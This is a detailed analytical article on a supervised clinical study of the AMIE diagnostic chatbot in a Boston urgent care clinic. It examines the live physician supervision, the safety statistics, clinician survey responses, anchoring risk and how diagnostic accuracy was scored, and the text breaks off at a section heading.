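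The team withheld AMIE's reasoning from the treating clinicians, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. The study therefore did not test whether showing physicians a chatbot's reasoning improves their diagnoses, though Brodeur and colleagues also conclude that it is unlikely to.

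## Live supervision by a physician

A physician watched every chat from beginning to end, so the researchers did not have to rely on AMIE's confidence to decide which chats needed a physician's attention. They learned only after the study that its confidence was a poor guide to this.

Seven internists from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center supervised the chats, with an average of about 14 completed chats each. All were board-certified, meaning they had met the national standard for specialists in internal medicine. Brodeur and colleagues call them "AI supervisors". Their job was to protect the patient, not to help AMIE reach a diagnosis, so "safety supervisors" is a better description.

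### How a supervised session worked

A session began as a secure video call. The patient joined from a computer, logged in with a username and password created for the study, and allowed microphone access and screen sharing. Some patients needed help with these steps while the supervisor waited. Once the chat began, the supervisor kept their camera and microphone off and followed the conversation on the patient's shared screen.

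The supervisor saw each of AMIE's messages at the same time as the patient and could not approve or edit it first. If AMIE had told someone that a harmless lump was probably cancer, the supervisor could have stepped in within seconds, but the patient might already have read the message. The shared screen showed only the chat window, not AMIE's running notes, so the supervisor could not catch a mistaken diagnosis in the notes before AMIE sent it to the patient.

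When the chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call. The supervisor was to address any concerns, clear up confusion and correct AMIE's errors, including hallucinations (statements made up by the model). Supervisors then completed a short survey for every patient, recording whether they had interrupted the chat for safety reasons and, if so, why.

The debrief gave a doctor the chance to correct AMIE's mistakes and reassure patients before the appointment. But because patients rated AMIE only after this conversation, AMIE's own effect is harder to isolate.

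The supervisor was never the clinician who saw the patient at the visit. This gave each patient a fresh assessment by a second clinician, but someone had to tell that clinician what the supervisor had noticed. The clinician received the chat transcript and an automatic summary. If a supervisor corrected a mistake aloud, the transcript would still contain the mistake, and the clinician might hear about the correction only from the patient.

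### Four reasons to stop a chat

The supervisors' safety training covered four criteria for stopping a chat, along with a plan for what to do in each case. A supervisor had to interrupt if:

- the patient or someone else seemed to be in immediate danger, for example because the patient mentioned suicide
- the conversation with AMIE was causing the patient serious distress
- something in the conversation could lead to medical harm, such as advice to ignore a dangerous symptom
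- the patient asked to end the session

Brodeur and colleagues made the criteria broad so that many kinds of problem could qualify. The criterion on medical harm leaves the most to the supervisor's judgement. If AMIE never asked a patient with back pain about bladder control, one supervisor might see the omission as potentially harmful and stop the chat, while another might wait and ask the question in the debrief. Either choice would protect the patient, but only the first would count as a safety stop. Since a debrief always followed, supervisors had good reason to leave any problem that could wait a few minutes until then. The number of stops may therefore understate the number of problems they noticed.

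Only one supervisor watched each chat, so there was no second live opinion on whether it should continue. Some supervisors were also not independent of the research. They belonged to the group of eight physicians, all authors on the paper, who later rated the conversations, although nobody rated a chat they had supervised. This overlap is more of a concern in borderline cases than when a patient is in obvious danger, because a doctor then has strong professional reasons to step in. In a borderline case, a stop would have counted against a system that the supervisor was helping to test.

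### The pilot and the planned pause

The researchers began with a pilot in which five of the clinic's attending physicians, its most experienced group of clinicians, saw the first ten patients to use AMIE.

The team then paused recruitment, as planned, while hospital staff reviewed all the pilot data, including the chat transcripts, to check that the supervision was working. Recruitment resumed afterwards with no changes to the protocol, so it is reasonable that the published figures appear to count the pilot patients among the 100.

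A pilot with ten patients can reveal frequent faults but is likely to miss occasional ones. A fault that affects one chat in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten chats, while one that affects one chat in 50 has only an 18% chance. The pilot was therefore mainly a way to test the procedure, including whether supervisors could follow the chats and whether the debriefs took place.

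The biggest known change to the system came later, with the switch to a smaller model halfway through the study. The paper's account of the switch doesn't mention a second pause. Live supervision continued, so patients kept their main protection, but a short review of the first ten chats with the new model would have been a sensible extra check.

### Other safeguards before and after the chat

The supervisor was one of several safeguards. To see how they worked together, suppose the invented patient with back pain has a slipped disc pressing on the nerves at the base of her spine. This rare condition can permanently damage bladder control and usually needs emergency surgery.

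The clinic's triage staff screened patients first. They were supposed to send any patient who reported losing control of their bladder straight to an emergency department instead of letting them enter the study. The research team then screened the remaining patients and excluded those with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint.

As a further safeguard, AMIE was designed to ask about warning signs, suggest emergency care if necessary, present its diagnoses as possibilities and leave treatment to the clinician. If it failed to ask about a warning sign, such as bladder problems, the supervisor could interrupt or raise the question in the debrief.

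The treating clinician then received the report and saw the patient within five days of the chat. At an in-person visit, the clinician could test her reflexes and leg strength. If she saw a resident, an attending physician also had to oversee the plan. Eight weeks later, a panel of physicians read her record. Their review could show whether something had gone wrong, but it came too late to protect her.

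These safeguards were not fully independent, because triage staff, AMIE and the supervisor all depended heavily on what the patient told them. If she was too embarrassed to mention a bladder problem, or thought it had nothing to do with her back, all three could miss it unless one of them asked. No clinician could examine her until the visit, and with this condition a five-day delay could cause lasting damage.

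Good outcomes under this much protection are weak evidence of how AMIE would perform on its own. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, the professional body for British family doctors, noted in comments published by Hits Radio that a doctor had closely supervised every conversation and spoken to the patient afterwards, so the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without that oversight.

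### What the supervisors recorded

The supervisors did not stop any chats under the four criteria, but they sometimes corrected AMIE or added to what it had told the patient. The journal version of the study appears to report more such cases than the preprint.

Hits Radio's account of the *Lancet* paper says AMIE hallucinated in one conversation and someone added clinical information in five. Live Well News says physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats. The total would be five if the hallucination was in one of the five chats with added information, and six otherwise.

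The preprint describes only three such occasions. In one, a supervisor asked the patient more about their symptoms to check for a possible emergency and found none. In another, a supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a supervisor corrected an error after AMIE described a past operation as upcoming.

These three remarks fit within the later figures if the wrong surgery date is the one hallucination and the other two are among the five additions. The *Lancet* version would then include three further additions, perhaps because the researchers used a broader definition or rechecked their records. The higher count, six in 100, better reflects how much work the supervisors did, but it is still small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 13%. If the 6% rate held for all 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study, a physician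 would have had to correct or add something about 87 times.

Of the three occasions in the preprint, two involved emergency care and one involved a false statement. In the earlier test with patient actors, specialists had found no significant advantage for AMIE in either area. Three remarks are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest where a supervisor's attention is most useful.

The supervisors' records also do not include everything that went wrong. Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. This appears to be the only "somewhat harmful" rating in the preprint, which came from a survey that treating clinicians filled in after the visit. The supervisor may have judged the patient's distress too mild to justify stopping the conversation, or the anxiety may have developed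 later. Supervision ended with the debrief, and a patient could then wait up to five days before seeing a clinician.

The clinicians who had read AMIE's report returned 44 surveys, one of which gave a rating of "somewhat harmful". With so few surveys, the true share of visits that would get this rating could be as high as about 10%.

An absence of safety stops does not rule out a fair number of mistakes, or some harm. The wrong surgery date was an error that probably hurt nobody. Mentioning cancer may have been medically reasonable, but it frightened a patient. In ten of the 98 analysed cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses did not include the correct one or anything very close to it, but the supervisors had no reason to stop those chats because nobody knew the final diagnosis at the time.

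### How much 100 chats can show about safety

Even if the supervisors caught every problem that met the criteria, zero stops in 100 chats would not mean the risk was zero. Suppose each chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, independent of the other chats. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is then (1 − *p*)^100, which falls as *p* rises.

By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest risk still reasonably consistent with the result. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of chats.

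The same formula gives the chance of seeing no stops at other levels of risk, and the number of chats without a stop that researchers would need to rule each level out:

| True share of chats needing a stop | Chance of no stops in 100 chats | Chats without a stop needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 3% | 5% | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

Brodeur and colleagues consider 100 patients adequate for measuring safety and feasibility. That is enough to detect common problems but not rare ones. If one chat in 20 had needed to be stopped, the supervisors would almost certainly have encountered at least one. But if one chat in 1,000 put a patient in serious danger, nine out of ten studies of this size would include no such case.

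Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 that a chat would need to be stopped would take about 3,000 chats in which the supervising physician never had to step in. At this study's pace of 100 chats in eight months, that would take 20 years. If AMIE had chatted with a patient before every urgent care visit at the clinic, reaching 3,000 chats would have taken just under a year and a half. The main obstacles to running that many chats are recruiting patients and finding enough physicians to supervise.

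The 3% limit also holds only if supervisors noticed every chat that met the criteria. If they noticed only four in five, the limit would rise to about 3.7%. They may well have missed some, because attention tends to drift when people follow a smooth conversation for a long time without taking part. Since no supervisor had to stop a chat, the study also did not test how quickly or how well they could have done so.

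#### The chats that ended early

Another problem with counting safety stops among the 100 completed chats is that any chat a supervisor stopped would not have been completed. The 114 patients who began a session are the more informative group.

Brodeur and colleagues report no safety stops across all patient interactions. If they labelled the 14 incomplete sessions correctly, there were zero stops among 114 patients, and the upper limit falls slightly, to 2.6%. But some of those 14 patients may have exchanged few or no messages with AMIE, so their sessions add little evidence that its conversations were safe.

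The labels matter most for the two patients who raised pregnancy and mental health. Classing them as exclusions is correct under the protocol, because neither topic automatically met one of the four criteria for a stop. In ordinary use, however, a clinic would probably say that in both cases the chatbot reached a subject it was not supposed to handle and a person had to take over. If both counted as stops, the rate would be two in 114, or 1.8%, with an upper limit of about 5.4%.

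A smaller question is how to classify the patients with technical problems. A request to end the session was one of the four criteria, and a person who gives up after struggling with a shared screen may well ask to stop. Recording that as a technical failure makes sense if the aim is to measure dangerous conversations. But the main safety outcome in the preprint was the number and type of chat terminations, and a table listing the reason for each of the 14 would have let readers judge the classification.

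### The patients who missed their visits

The two missed visits matter because the appointment was the last chance to catch any harm. One was a telehealth appointment that the clinic cancelled for legal reasons.

The patient whose symptoms had cleared up is more relevant to AMIE's safety. Someone who feels better may reasonably skip an appointment, but a reassuring chat could make skipping it easier, even when the improvement is only temporary. Nothing in the published account suggests that AMIE influenced this patient, and the records showed no harm to either patient from missing the visit.

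Brodeur and colleagues treat the low number of missed visits as a sign that AMIE did not disrupt care, but they acknowledge that study volunteers may be unusually engaged with their health. They do not compare the missed-visit rate with the clinic's usual rate for urgent care visits. Such a comparison would have been rough, because only two visits were missed and the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

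### Patients knew that a doctor was watching

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The patients could neither see nor hear the supervisor during the chat, but they knew a doctor was there. Brodeur and colleagues accept that this may have improved AMIE's results.

The paper's main example is that patients under supervision were probably less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online about their condition. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe. A person alone at home might insist that chest pain is only heartburn because a website says so, and keep pressing until the chatbot agrees. Few people would do this with a doctor watching, so the study offers little evidence about how AMIE would respond.

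Being watched could also affect patients in other ways. A patient who knows that a doctor will correct any mistakes may find a list of alarming diagnoses easier to bear, so the chat would be less likely to be stopped for distress. Patients may also answer more carefully, which would help AMIE's diagnoses, but some may leave out embarrassing details, which would make AMIE look worse than it would in private. Still, two patients brought up pregnancy and mental health during their supervised chats.

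Brodeur and colleagues add that observation may have inflated patients' ratings in the surveys and interviews, but argue that this information is still vital for assessing feasibility and safety. They are right about feasibility, because doctors would also be watching in a clinic that offered a similar supervised service. The results are much less informative about a service in which patients chat unsupervised.

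Secretly watching patients would avoid the problem but would be hard to reconcile with informed consent. Once researchers had enough evidence that a delay was safe, they could instead compare live supervision with having a physician read the transcript soon after the chat.

### No patient had an emergency

The researchers relied on the clinic's triage to screen out patients who needed emergency care, and no patient in the study needed it. Relying on triage was right for a first test, but it meant the study did not test whether AMIE could recognise when a patient cannot wait for an appointment, which is one of the most important things a medical chatbot has to do.

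Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that AMIE, like other medical chatbots, can suggest immediate action such as a trip to the emergency room, and that the study still provides evidence that such a system can be safe for most urgent care complaints. The first claim rests on earlier simulations with older versions of AMIE. The second is reasonable if "most" excludes the complaints where a mistake would do the greatest harm.

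A test of another chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, shows why good performance on ordinary cases is not enough. The system underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately. It also correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases. The most dangerous failures were at the two extremes of urgency, where an average over all cases could hide them. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

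That test involved a different system, so its error rate cannot be applied to AMIE. But the Boston study left out emergencies, where an underestimate is most dangerous. The closest case to an emergency was a patient whose symptoms a supervisor had to clarify. The patient was fine, but AMIE's questions had evidently not resolved the supervisor's concern.

Adding more patients from the same clinic would fill this gap slowly. If one in 200 patients who passed triage still had an emergency, a study of 100 would have about a 60% chance of including none. Even a study of 1,000 would include only about five emergencies, too few to measure how often AMIE recognised them. Researchers could learn more by testing the same version of AMIE on simulated emergencies, then studying it in a setting where emergencies are more common and staff are ready to act at once.

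### What the supervisors thought of the arrangement

The researchers invited all seven supervisors to an interview after the study, and five agreed. The researchers asked these five about safety, the burden of live supervision and technical obstacles, then looked for common themes in the interview notes.

Most difficulties came before the chat. Patients had trouble with the study's login details, microphone settings and screen sharing, and some needed step-by-step help. Many of these obstacles existed only because of the supervision. A patient using AMIE alone would not need to join a video call or share a screen, and could perhaps use a phone. An unsupervised service would therefore remove some of the practical burden, but it would also remove the protection that supervision provides.

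Once the chat was under way, the supervisors mostly watched. They described the conversations as intuitive and largely able to continue without help. Chats with older patients were longer and occupied a physician throughout, so the patients for whom a detailed history might be most useful also took the most time to supervise.

The supervisors found AMIE thorough and usually agreed with its interpretation of a case. That agreement is encouraging, but a supervisor who reads the same answers as AMIE, in the order AMIE asked for them, may be drawn towards the same conclusion. The supervisors compared AMIE to a resident and thought it worked best with clear supervision, easier set-up and stronger safeguards for high-risk cases.

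They also worried that AMIE might misjudge urgency in a serious case, reinforce the fears of patients who already worry a great deal about their health, or produce very long lists of diagnoses in complicated cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe these concerns as hypothetical, but the case of the patient who became anxious about a possible cancer suggests that the concern about anxiety was not entirely hypothetical.

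The supervisors saw that AMIE could save time by collecting and summarising a history before the visit, but they warned that patients and clinicians might come to rely on it too much. They were particularly concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first explanation one hears. A clinician who reads AMIE's list before meeting the patient may ask fewer questions about conditions not on it.

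## What the treating clinician received

The pre-visit report consisted of the full chat transcript and a summary that AMIE wrote afterward. AMIE had told the patient its possible diagnoses during the chat, so a clinician who read the transcript would see them and know which illnesses the patient might now be worrying about. According to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, patients had consented to their clinician receiving the report.

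A clinician with little time between patients will probably read the summary and skim the transcript, but the summary had less human oversight. The supervisor watched the chat as it happened, but AMIE wrote the summary afterwards, and Brodeur and colleagues describe no check on it before it was sent. Suppose the invented patient with back pain told AMIE that the pain began the day before she lifted some boxes. If the summary gave the lifting as the cause, it would suggest a strained muscle to her clinician, who could find the mistake only by reading the transcript or asking her.

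### What the researchers held back

Clinicians did not receive AMIE's management plan or its written reasoning, which was too long to read before a visit. The software stored the plan separately so the researchers could later compare it with the clinicians' own plans. Withholding the plan made sense because clinicians who read it might have borrowed from it.

The separation was incomplete, however, because patients could ask AMIE what might happen next, and its answers stayed in the transcript. If AMIE had told the invented patient that she might want to discuss a scan, her clinician could read that suggestion before deciding whether to order one. The researchers took no such precaution with the diagnoses, so clinicians could read AMIE's list before forming their own.

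### How the report reached the clinician

Because AMIE had no link to the medical record, the hospital had to store each transcript on its own secure systems before research staff emailed it to the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues write that these steps took time. The protocol allowed patients to chat with AMIE on the day of their visit, which may have left very little time for some of these deliveries. The researchers expect a closer connection with the clinic's systems to make delivery faster and automatic.

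Email also kept the report separate from the patient's medical record. A clinician preparing for a visit would normally open the record, and nothing there would show that a chat had taken place. If a colleague took over the appointment at short notice, the report could be in the wrong inbox. But the separation also stopped AMIE's mistakes, such as the wrong surgery date, from passing automatically into a record that other doctors would consult for years.

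Attendings and nurse practitioners received the reports for their own patients. For the 26 patients scheduled with a resident, research staff sent the report to the resident and not to the attending overseeing the plan. Residents at this clinic discuss their patients with whichever attending is available, so the staff could not predict which attending would need the report.

As a result, the least experienced doctors had to judge AMIE's report first, and the attending might hear about it only if the resident brought it up. An attending who had not read AMIE's list could consider the case afresh, which could be useful, but would still hear about the case from a resident whose account the report might have shaped. For the 12 patients scheduled with nurse practitioners, who worked without an attending's direct oversight, the nurse practitioner was the only clinician who could check AMIE's suggestions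 before they affected treatment.

The clinician was not necessarily the patient's regular one, and the preprint does not report how many were. Knowing the patient affects how well a clinician could check the report. In comments published by Hits Radio, Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs points out that family doctors build up knowledge of a patient's history and circumstances over time. A doctor who had prescribed the invented patient's steroid tablets might notice at once that the report left them out, while one meeting her for the first time would have to find them in the record.

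### From 98 visits to 44 answers

After each visit, the researchers asked the clinician to fill in a short online survey. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits (61%). Patients returned about 90% of their surveys, and the safety supervisors returned all of theirs.

In 16 of the 60 surveys, the clinician reported having had no chance to read the report before the appointment. The other 44 surveys, covering 45% of the visits, came from clinicians who had read it. The survey asked clinicians who had not read the report why, but Brodeur and colleagues do not break down the answers. They mention the slow delivery process as an obstacle, but it is unclear how many reports arrived late and how many reached a clinician who was too busy to open them.

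"Read" may also be too strong for the other 44. The survey asked whether the clinician had had an opportunity to review AMIE's information, so a clinician could answer yes after glancing at the summary or studying the whole transcript.

Some clinicians saw several patients and completed more than one of the 44 surveys, so one enthusiastic or irritated doctor could account for several answers. Ordinary margins of error assume independent answers, so they would make the results look more precise than they are.

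### How clinicians rated the report

The answers from the 44 surveys were mostly favourable:

| Question | Yes | Neutral | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the report help with preparing for the visit? | 33 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Was preparing with it harmless? | 30 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Did the clinician trust the information? | 28 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| May it have changed what the clinician did? | 25 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

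Of the 33 positive answers on preparation, 18 were "very helpful" and 15 were "somewhat helpful". Live Well News also reports 33 out of 44 for the *Lancet* version. These answers are the best evidence that the report was useful to clinicians, although the clinicians were volunteers judging their own preparation.

Clinicians called the report helpful in 33 surveys but expressed trust in it in only 28, so in at least five cases a clinician found it helpful without saying that they trusted it. That is a sensible way to use an unverified history, because a list of symptoms can suggest what to ask even if the clinician intends to confirm every item.

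The harm question is harder to interpret because it is unclear what clinicians meant by its middle options. The scale ran from "harmless" through "somewhat harmless" and "neither harmful nor harmless" to "very harmful". Twenty-five chose "harmless". Thirteen chose the neutral option, which might mean that they saw no effect or that they could not tell. The single "somewhat harmful" answer concerned the patient whom AMIE had made anxious about cancer.

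The question also asked only about using the chat to prepare for the visit. Clinicians who had not read the report could mark the question as not applicable, even if the chat had upset their patient. Harm from a chat could therefore go uncounted when the clinician knew least about what AMIE had told the patient.

In 25 surveys, the clinician said the emailed report had definitely (9) or probably (16) changed what they did during the visit. This count does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A clinician might have asked about a symptom they would otherwise have missed, or ordered an unnecessary test to rule out something on AMIE's list. The survey had a space for explaining the change, and those explanations would be more informative than the count.

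The survey may also have encouraged favourable answers. The question about why the report had been helpful or unhelpful included three sample reasons, all of them benefits. One was that the information had allowed the clinician to "focus my questions more narrowly".

#### What the missing surveys could hide

Clinicians had a chance to read the report before 44 of the 60 visits with a survey, which gives the published figure of 73%. The other 38 visits had no survey, so the share for all 98 could be as low as 45%, if clinicians had no chance to read the report before any of those 38, or as high as 84%, if they had the chance before all of them. The published figure is probably too high for the whole study, because a clinician who had never opened the report had less reason to fill in a form about it.

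The share of readers who found the report helpful is also uncertain. If clinicians read the report before all 38 of these visits and never found it helpful, that share would fall from 75% to 40%. If they always found it helpful, it would rise to 87%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide to conclude that three-quarters of clinicians found the report helpful across the whole study. In the surveys, clinicians reported both reading the report and finding it helpful for 33 of 98 visits, about a third.

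Clinicians might also have reported harm in some of the 38 missing surveys. Three more "somewhat harmful" ratings would raise their share from 2% to about 5%, even if a clinician had read the report every time. Clinicians would probably have reported a serious worry about a patient, so severe problems are less likely to have gone unreported than minor ones.

### What ten clinicians said in interviews

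The researchers interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study. Most were probably attendings, since the residents and nurse practitioners each saw far fewer patients. These ten had the most experience with the reports, but a resident who received only one may have viewed it differently.

The clinicians mainly told the researchers that the visit had shifted from gathering information to checking it. In an ordinary visit, the invented patient's clinician would start by asking what was wrong, when it started and where it hurt. With the report, the clinician could start by confirming that the pain ran down her left leg, then examine her and discuss what to do. The clinicians also said they built rapport faster and had more time for advice and treatment decisions.

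The clinicians compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, who in the United States is usually just starting to work with patients full time. They meant this largely as praise, because the summaries often contained more detail than standard intake notes. The comparison is also a good guide to how much to rely on them, since a doctor may welcome a student's careful history but would not base treatment on it. The safety supervisors had gone further and compared AMIE to a resident.

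The clinicians also noticed that patients arrived with their thoughts in order and could tell a coherent story, unlike patients who had searched for their symptoms online and brought in scraps of information that did not fit their case. Some of the 20 patients interviewed agreed that the chat had made it easier to talk to their clinician. Others could not have known, however, because the team moved later interviews to straight after the chat, before the visit.

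The clinicians thought that patients were less anxious as well, though the patient frightened by a possible cancer was an exception.

Some clinicians complained that they had to prepare twice for the same patient, because AMIE's report did not arrive during the time they normally set aside to review patients' records. They could read it on arrival and then look the patient up again before the visit, or leave it and risk forgetting it. Brodeur and colleagues regard this as a workflow problem that better timing could solve. They are probably right, since a report inside the medical record would be there when the clinician prepared. But a clinic would still need to make time for clinicians to read it, and the study did not include visit length as an outcome, so the claim that the report saved time rests on impressions.

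Brodeur and colleagues based these findings on common themes they found in the interview notes. They do not report how many clinicians raised each point, so the complaint about double preparation could have come from two people or eight.

### The clinician as a safeguard

The treating clinician could examine the patient, consult the medical record and order tests even without reading the report. If the report went unread, the patient still received care, but AMIE's statements to the patient went unchecked. If AMIE had told the invented patient that her pain might be a sign of cancer, a clinician who had not seen the transcript would not know that she needed reassurance unless she mentioned it.

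The report also gave the clinician a chance to catch a warning sign that the supervisor had missed. The paper does not describe a deadline for opening the email, however, so such a sign could have gone unnoticed until the appointment.

Reading the report carries a different risk, the anchoring that the supervisors warned about. Suppose AMIE's list of possible diagnoses for the invented patient begins with a strained muscle and leaves out a spinal fracture. Her clinician expects a muscle problem, asks about lifting and posture, hears answers that fit, and never asks about steroid tablets. The shift from gathering information to checking it makes this more likely, because a clinician confirming AMIE's history may not notice what AMIE failed to ask.

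If the 44 visits in which the clinician is known to have read AMIE's output were typical of all 98, the clinician saw a list with a misleading first diagnosis before about 19 of those 44 visits, and a list without the right diagnosis before four or five.

A list can also protect against anchoring. A clinician who settled on a strained muscle before reading AMIE's list may reconsider after seeing a slipped disc on it. AMIE's longer lists would help in such cases.

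The study could not measure either effect. The survey asked clinicians for their own differential diagnosis only after the visit, when the lists of those who had read the report might already reflect AMIE's. The researchers would have needed a second list, written before the clinician opened the report. They could also have checked whether clinicians who read the report agreed with AMIE more often than those who did not, but with 44 surveys in one group and 16 in the other, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points.

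Anchoring could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was. The panel that decided the final diagnoses did not see AMIE's output, but it worked from medical records that the treating clinicians had helped to write. If a clinician adopted AMIE's first suggestion without ordering any tests and the symptoms then cleared up, AMIE would appear from the record to have been right.

#### Evidence from other trials

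The 2026 review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a much larger trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that took patients' histories and wrote similar reports for specialists, including suggested diagnoses and tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people at two centres and analysed results for 2,069. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Patients and their carers also rated communication as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

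These results, from a randomised comparison, support what the Boston clinicians said about efficiency and rapport. But consultations may have been 29% shorter because specialists skipped questions that patients had already answered, or because they accepted the report's diagnosis too quickly. The better communication ratings do not show which, because patients can be pleased with a friendly visit that reaches the wrong conclusion. The specialists seem to have valued the history highly, since 56 of the 72 physicians who found PreA useful named history collection among its best features.

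*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) tested reliance on AMIE more directly. General cardiologists assessed real patients' records and heart tests with or without AMIE's help, as decided at random. Specialists then graded the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had helped with. This comparison can measure whether doctors do better or worse with AMIE overall. To isolate anchoring, researchers would also have to check whether, in cases where AMIE's report was wrong, doctors who had read it made the same mistake more often than those who had not.

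The cardiologists could also question AMIE about its report. The Boston clinicians received a finished document, so a clinician who wanted to know whether AMIE had asked about fever, for example, could only search the transcript or ask the patient.

A clinic worried about anchoring could send its clinicians the history first and hold back the diagnoses until they had made their own list. This would be harder with AMIE as the Boston study used it, because the patients had already seen the diagnoses and could mention one at the start of the visit, for example by asking about a slipped disc.

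## How the results were judged

The researchers registered three groups of primary outcomes, the main results a study sets out to measure. The first was the number and type of chats that supervisors ended. They ended none for safety reasons. The second was the quality of AMIE's conversations, as judged by the patients and by physicians who read the transcripts. The third was the experience of patients and clinicians, as reported in surveys.

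The secondary outcomes were the interviews and what Brodeur and colleagues call clinical reasoning, which covers how often AMIE's diagnoses were right and how its diagnoses and management plans compared with those of the treating clinicians. The diagnostic figures attracted the most press attention, but the researchers did not base the study's size on them. They chose 100 patients because the clinic could manage that many and because earlier tests with actors had been about as large. Researchers who set out to compare AMIE with doctors would normally first calculate how many patients they needed to detect a difference.

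The preprint omits the results for one part of the primary outcomes. After the visit, patients answered survey questions about whether the clinician seemed well informed, whether they had to repeat themselves, and whether the visit felt more efficient than it would have been without AI. Eighty-eight patients returned the survey. The preprint reports their attitudes to AI but not their answers to these questions, which were the most direct measure of whether AMIE had improved the visit.

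### How the panel set the final diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, Adam Rodman, Jacob Koshy and Peter Brodeur read the patient's medical record, including later laboratory results, scans and specialists' notes. They used it to determine the most reasonable final diagnosis, without seeing AMIE's output. The delay gave test results time to arrive and treatments time to work or fail.

Rodman and Koshy then scored AMIE's list against the final diagnosis on the Bond/Graber scale, a five-point scale from earlier research on diagnostic software. A list scores 5 if it contains that diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. If the invented patient with back pain had a slipped disc pressing on a nerve, a list that mentioned only a trapped nerve might score 4.

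The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as correct. AMIE's lists scored 5 in 80 cases, 4 in eight, 3 in eight, and lower in two. The headline accuracy of 90% includes the eight close but inexact matches that scored 4. Counting only exact matches would reduce it to 82%.

For each correct list, the two raters also noted how far down the right diagnosis appeared:

| Part of AMIE's list | Cases with the final diagnosis (of 98) | Share |
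|---|---|---|
| First entry only | 55 | 56.1% |
| First three | 73 | 74.5% |
| First five | 83 | 84.7% |
| First seven | 88 | 89.8% |
| First ten | 88 | 89.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first entry is wide, from about 46% to 66%, because there were so few patients. Hits Radio reports matching results for the *Lancet* version, with more than half for the first entry and 75% for the first three.

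The researchers did not score the clinicians' lists in the same way, so it is unclear whether 56% is better or worse than the clinicians' first choices would have scored. For many patients the comparison would have been circular anyway, because the clinician's diagnosis had become the final diagnosis.

### Test results and best guesses

A diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases, although Hits Radio writes that AMIE's suggestions matched the "eventual confirmed diagnosis". In the other 52, clinicians made a presumptive diagnosis without such a test. No specialist was involved in 35 of those 52, so the final diagnosis was the treating clinician's own judgement.

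This is normal in urgent care, where a cough or a sore back often clears up before anyone needs to investigate it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that a presumptive diagnosis is a weaker standard than one backed by a test or a specialist.

The researchers expected that AMIE might do worse on diagnoses that required tests, because the test results did not yet exist during the chat. Its accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 test-confirmed cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a large difference, so this result is weak evidence that AMIE does equally well on both kinds of case.

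The test-confirmed cases are still the best evidence that AMIE's lists were good, because reading a list may lead a clinician to order different tests but cannot change the result of a blood test.

The presumptive cases are more vulnerable to anchoring because the panel relied on records that the treating clinicians had helped to write. A systematic review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, describes the same problem in a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians there chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and its top suggestion in 60.9%. The review treats these figures as a measure of agreement rather than unbiased accuracy because the clinicians could see the AI's output. AMIE's figures for the 35 cases that relied on the treating clinician alone have much the same weakness.

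Presumptive diagnoses could also make AMIE look less accurate than it was. Suppose AMIE lists a slipped disc first for the invented patient, her clinician records a strained muscle, and the pain fades within a month without a scan. Slipped discs often improve on their own too, so AMIE's first diagnosis might be counted as wrong even if it was right.

### How the evaluators compared AMIE with the clinicians

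Eight board-certified internists compared the quality of the diagnoses and plans. Three of them rated each case separately, and the researchers used the median rating. The diagnosis panel had taken the clinicians' diagnosis lists and plans from the medical record. The internists rated each list and plan individually, then compared AMIE's with the clinician's side by side, in random order and without being told which was which.

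AMIE's unedited work would have been easy to recognise because its lists were longer and its plans read like a chatbot's. The researchers therefore shortened the longer list in each case, usually AMIE's, to match the other. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite both management plans in a chatbot's style, with two diagnostic, two treatment and two follow-up steps of 10 to 20 words each.

AMIE's lists were shortened to match the clinician's, so if the clinician had recorded two possible diagnoses, the evaluators saw only AMIE's first two. In 20 of the 98 cases, AMIE's list included the right diagnosis but not in the first two places, so shortening could remove it. But shortening also hid the length of AMIE's lists, which was a drawback.

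The format for the plans created a similar problem. The researchers told Gemini to add and remove nothing, but also to write exactly two steps under each heading. Gemini would have to squeeze a plan's five separate tests into two short steps or drop some, and it would have to pad a plan that had no treatment. As a result, economical and extravagant plans may have looked more alike to the evaluators than they originally were.

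The study team checked whether the rewriting had changed the medical content. The published table covers 30 of AMIE's outputs and 30 of the clinicians', although the text describes an audit of 270. Reviewers found three clinically significant differences in AMIE's outputs (one addition and two changes) and none in the clinicians'. The rewriting may therefore have altered the medical content of up to one in ten of AMIE's outputs, but the table does not show whether it made them better or worse.

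### What the evaluators found

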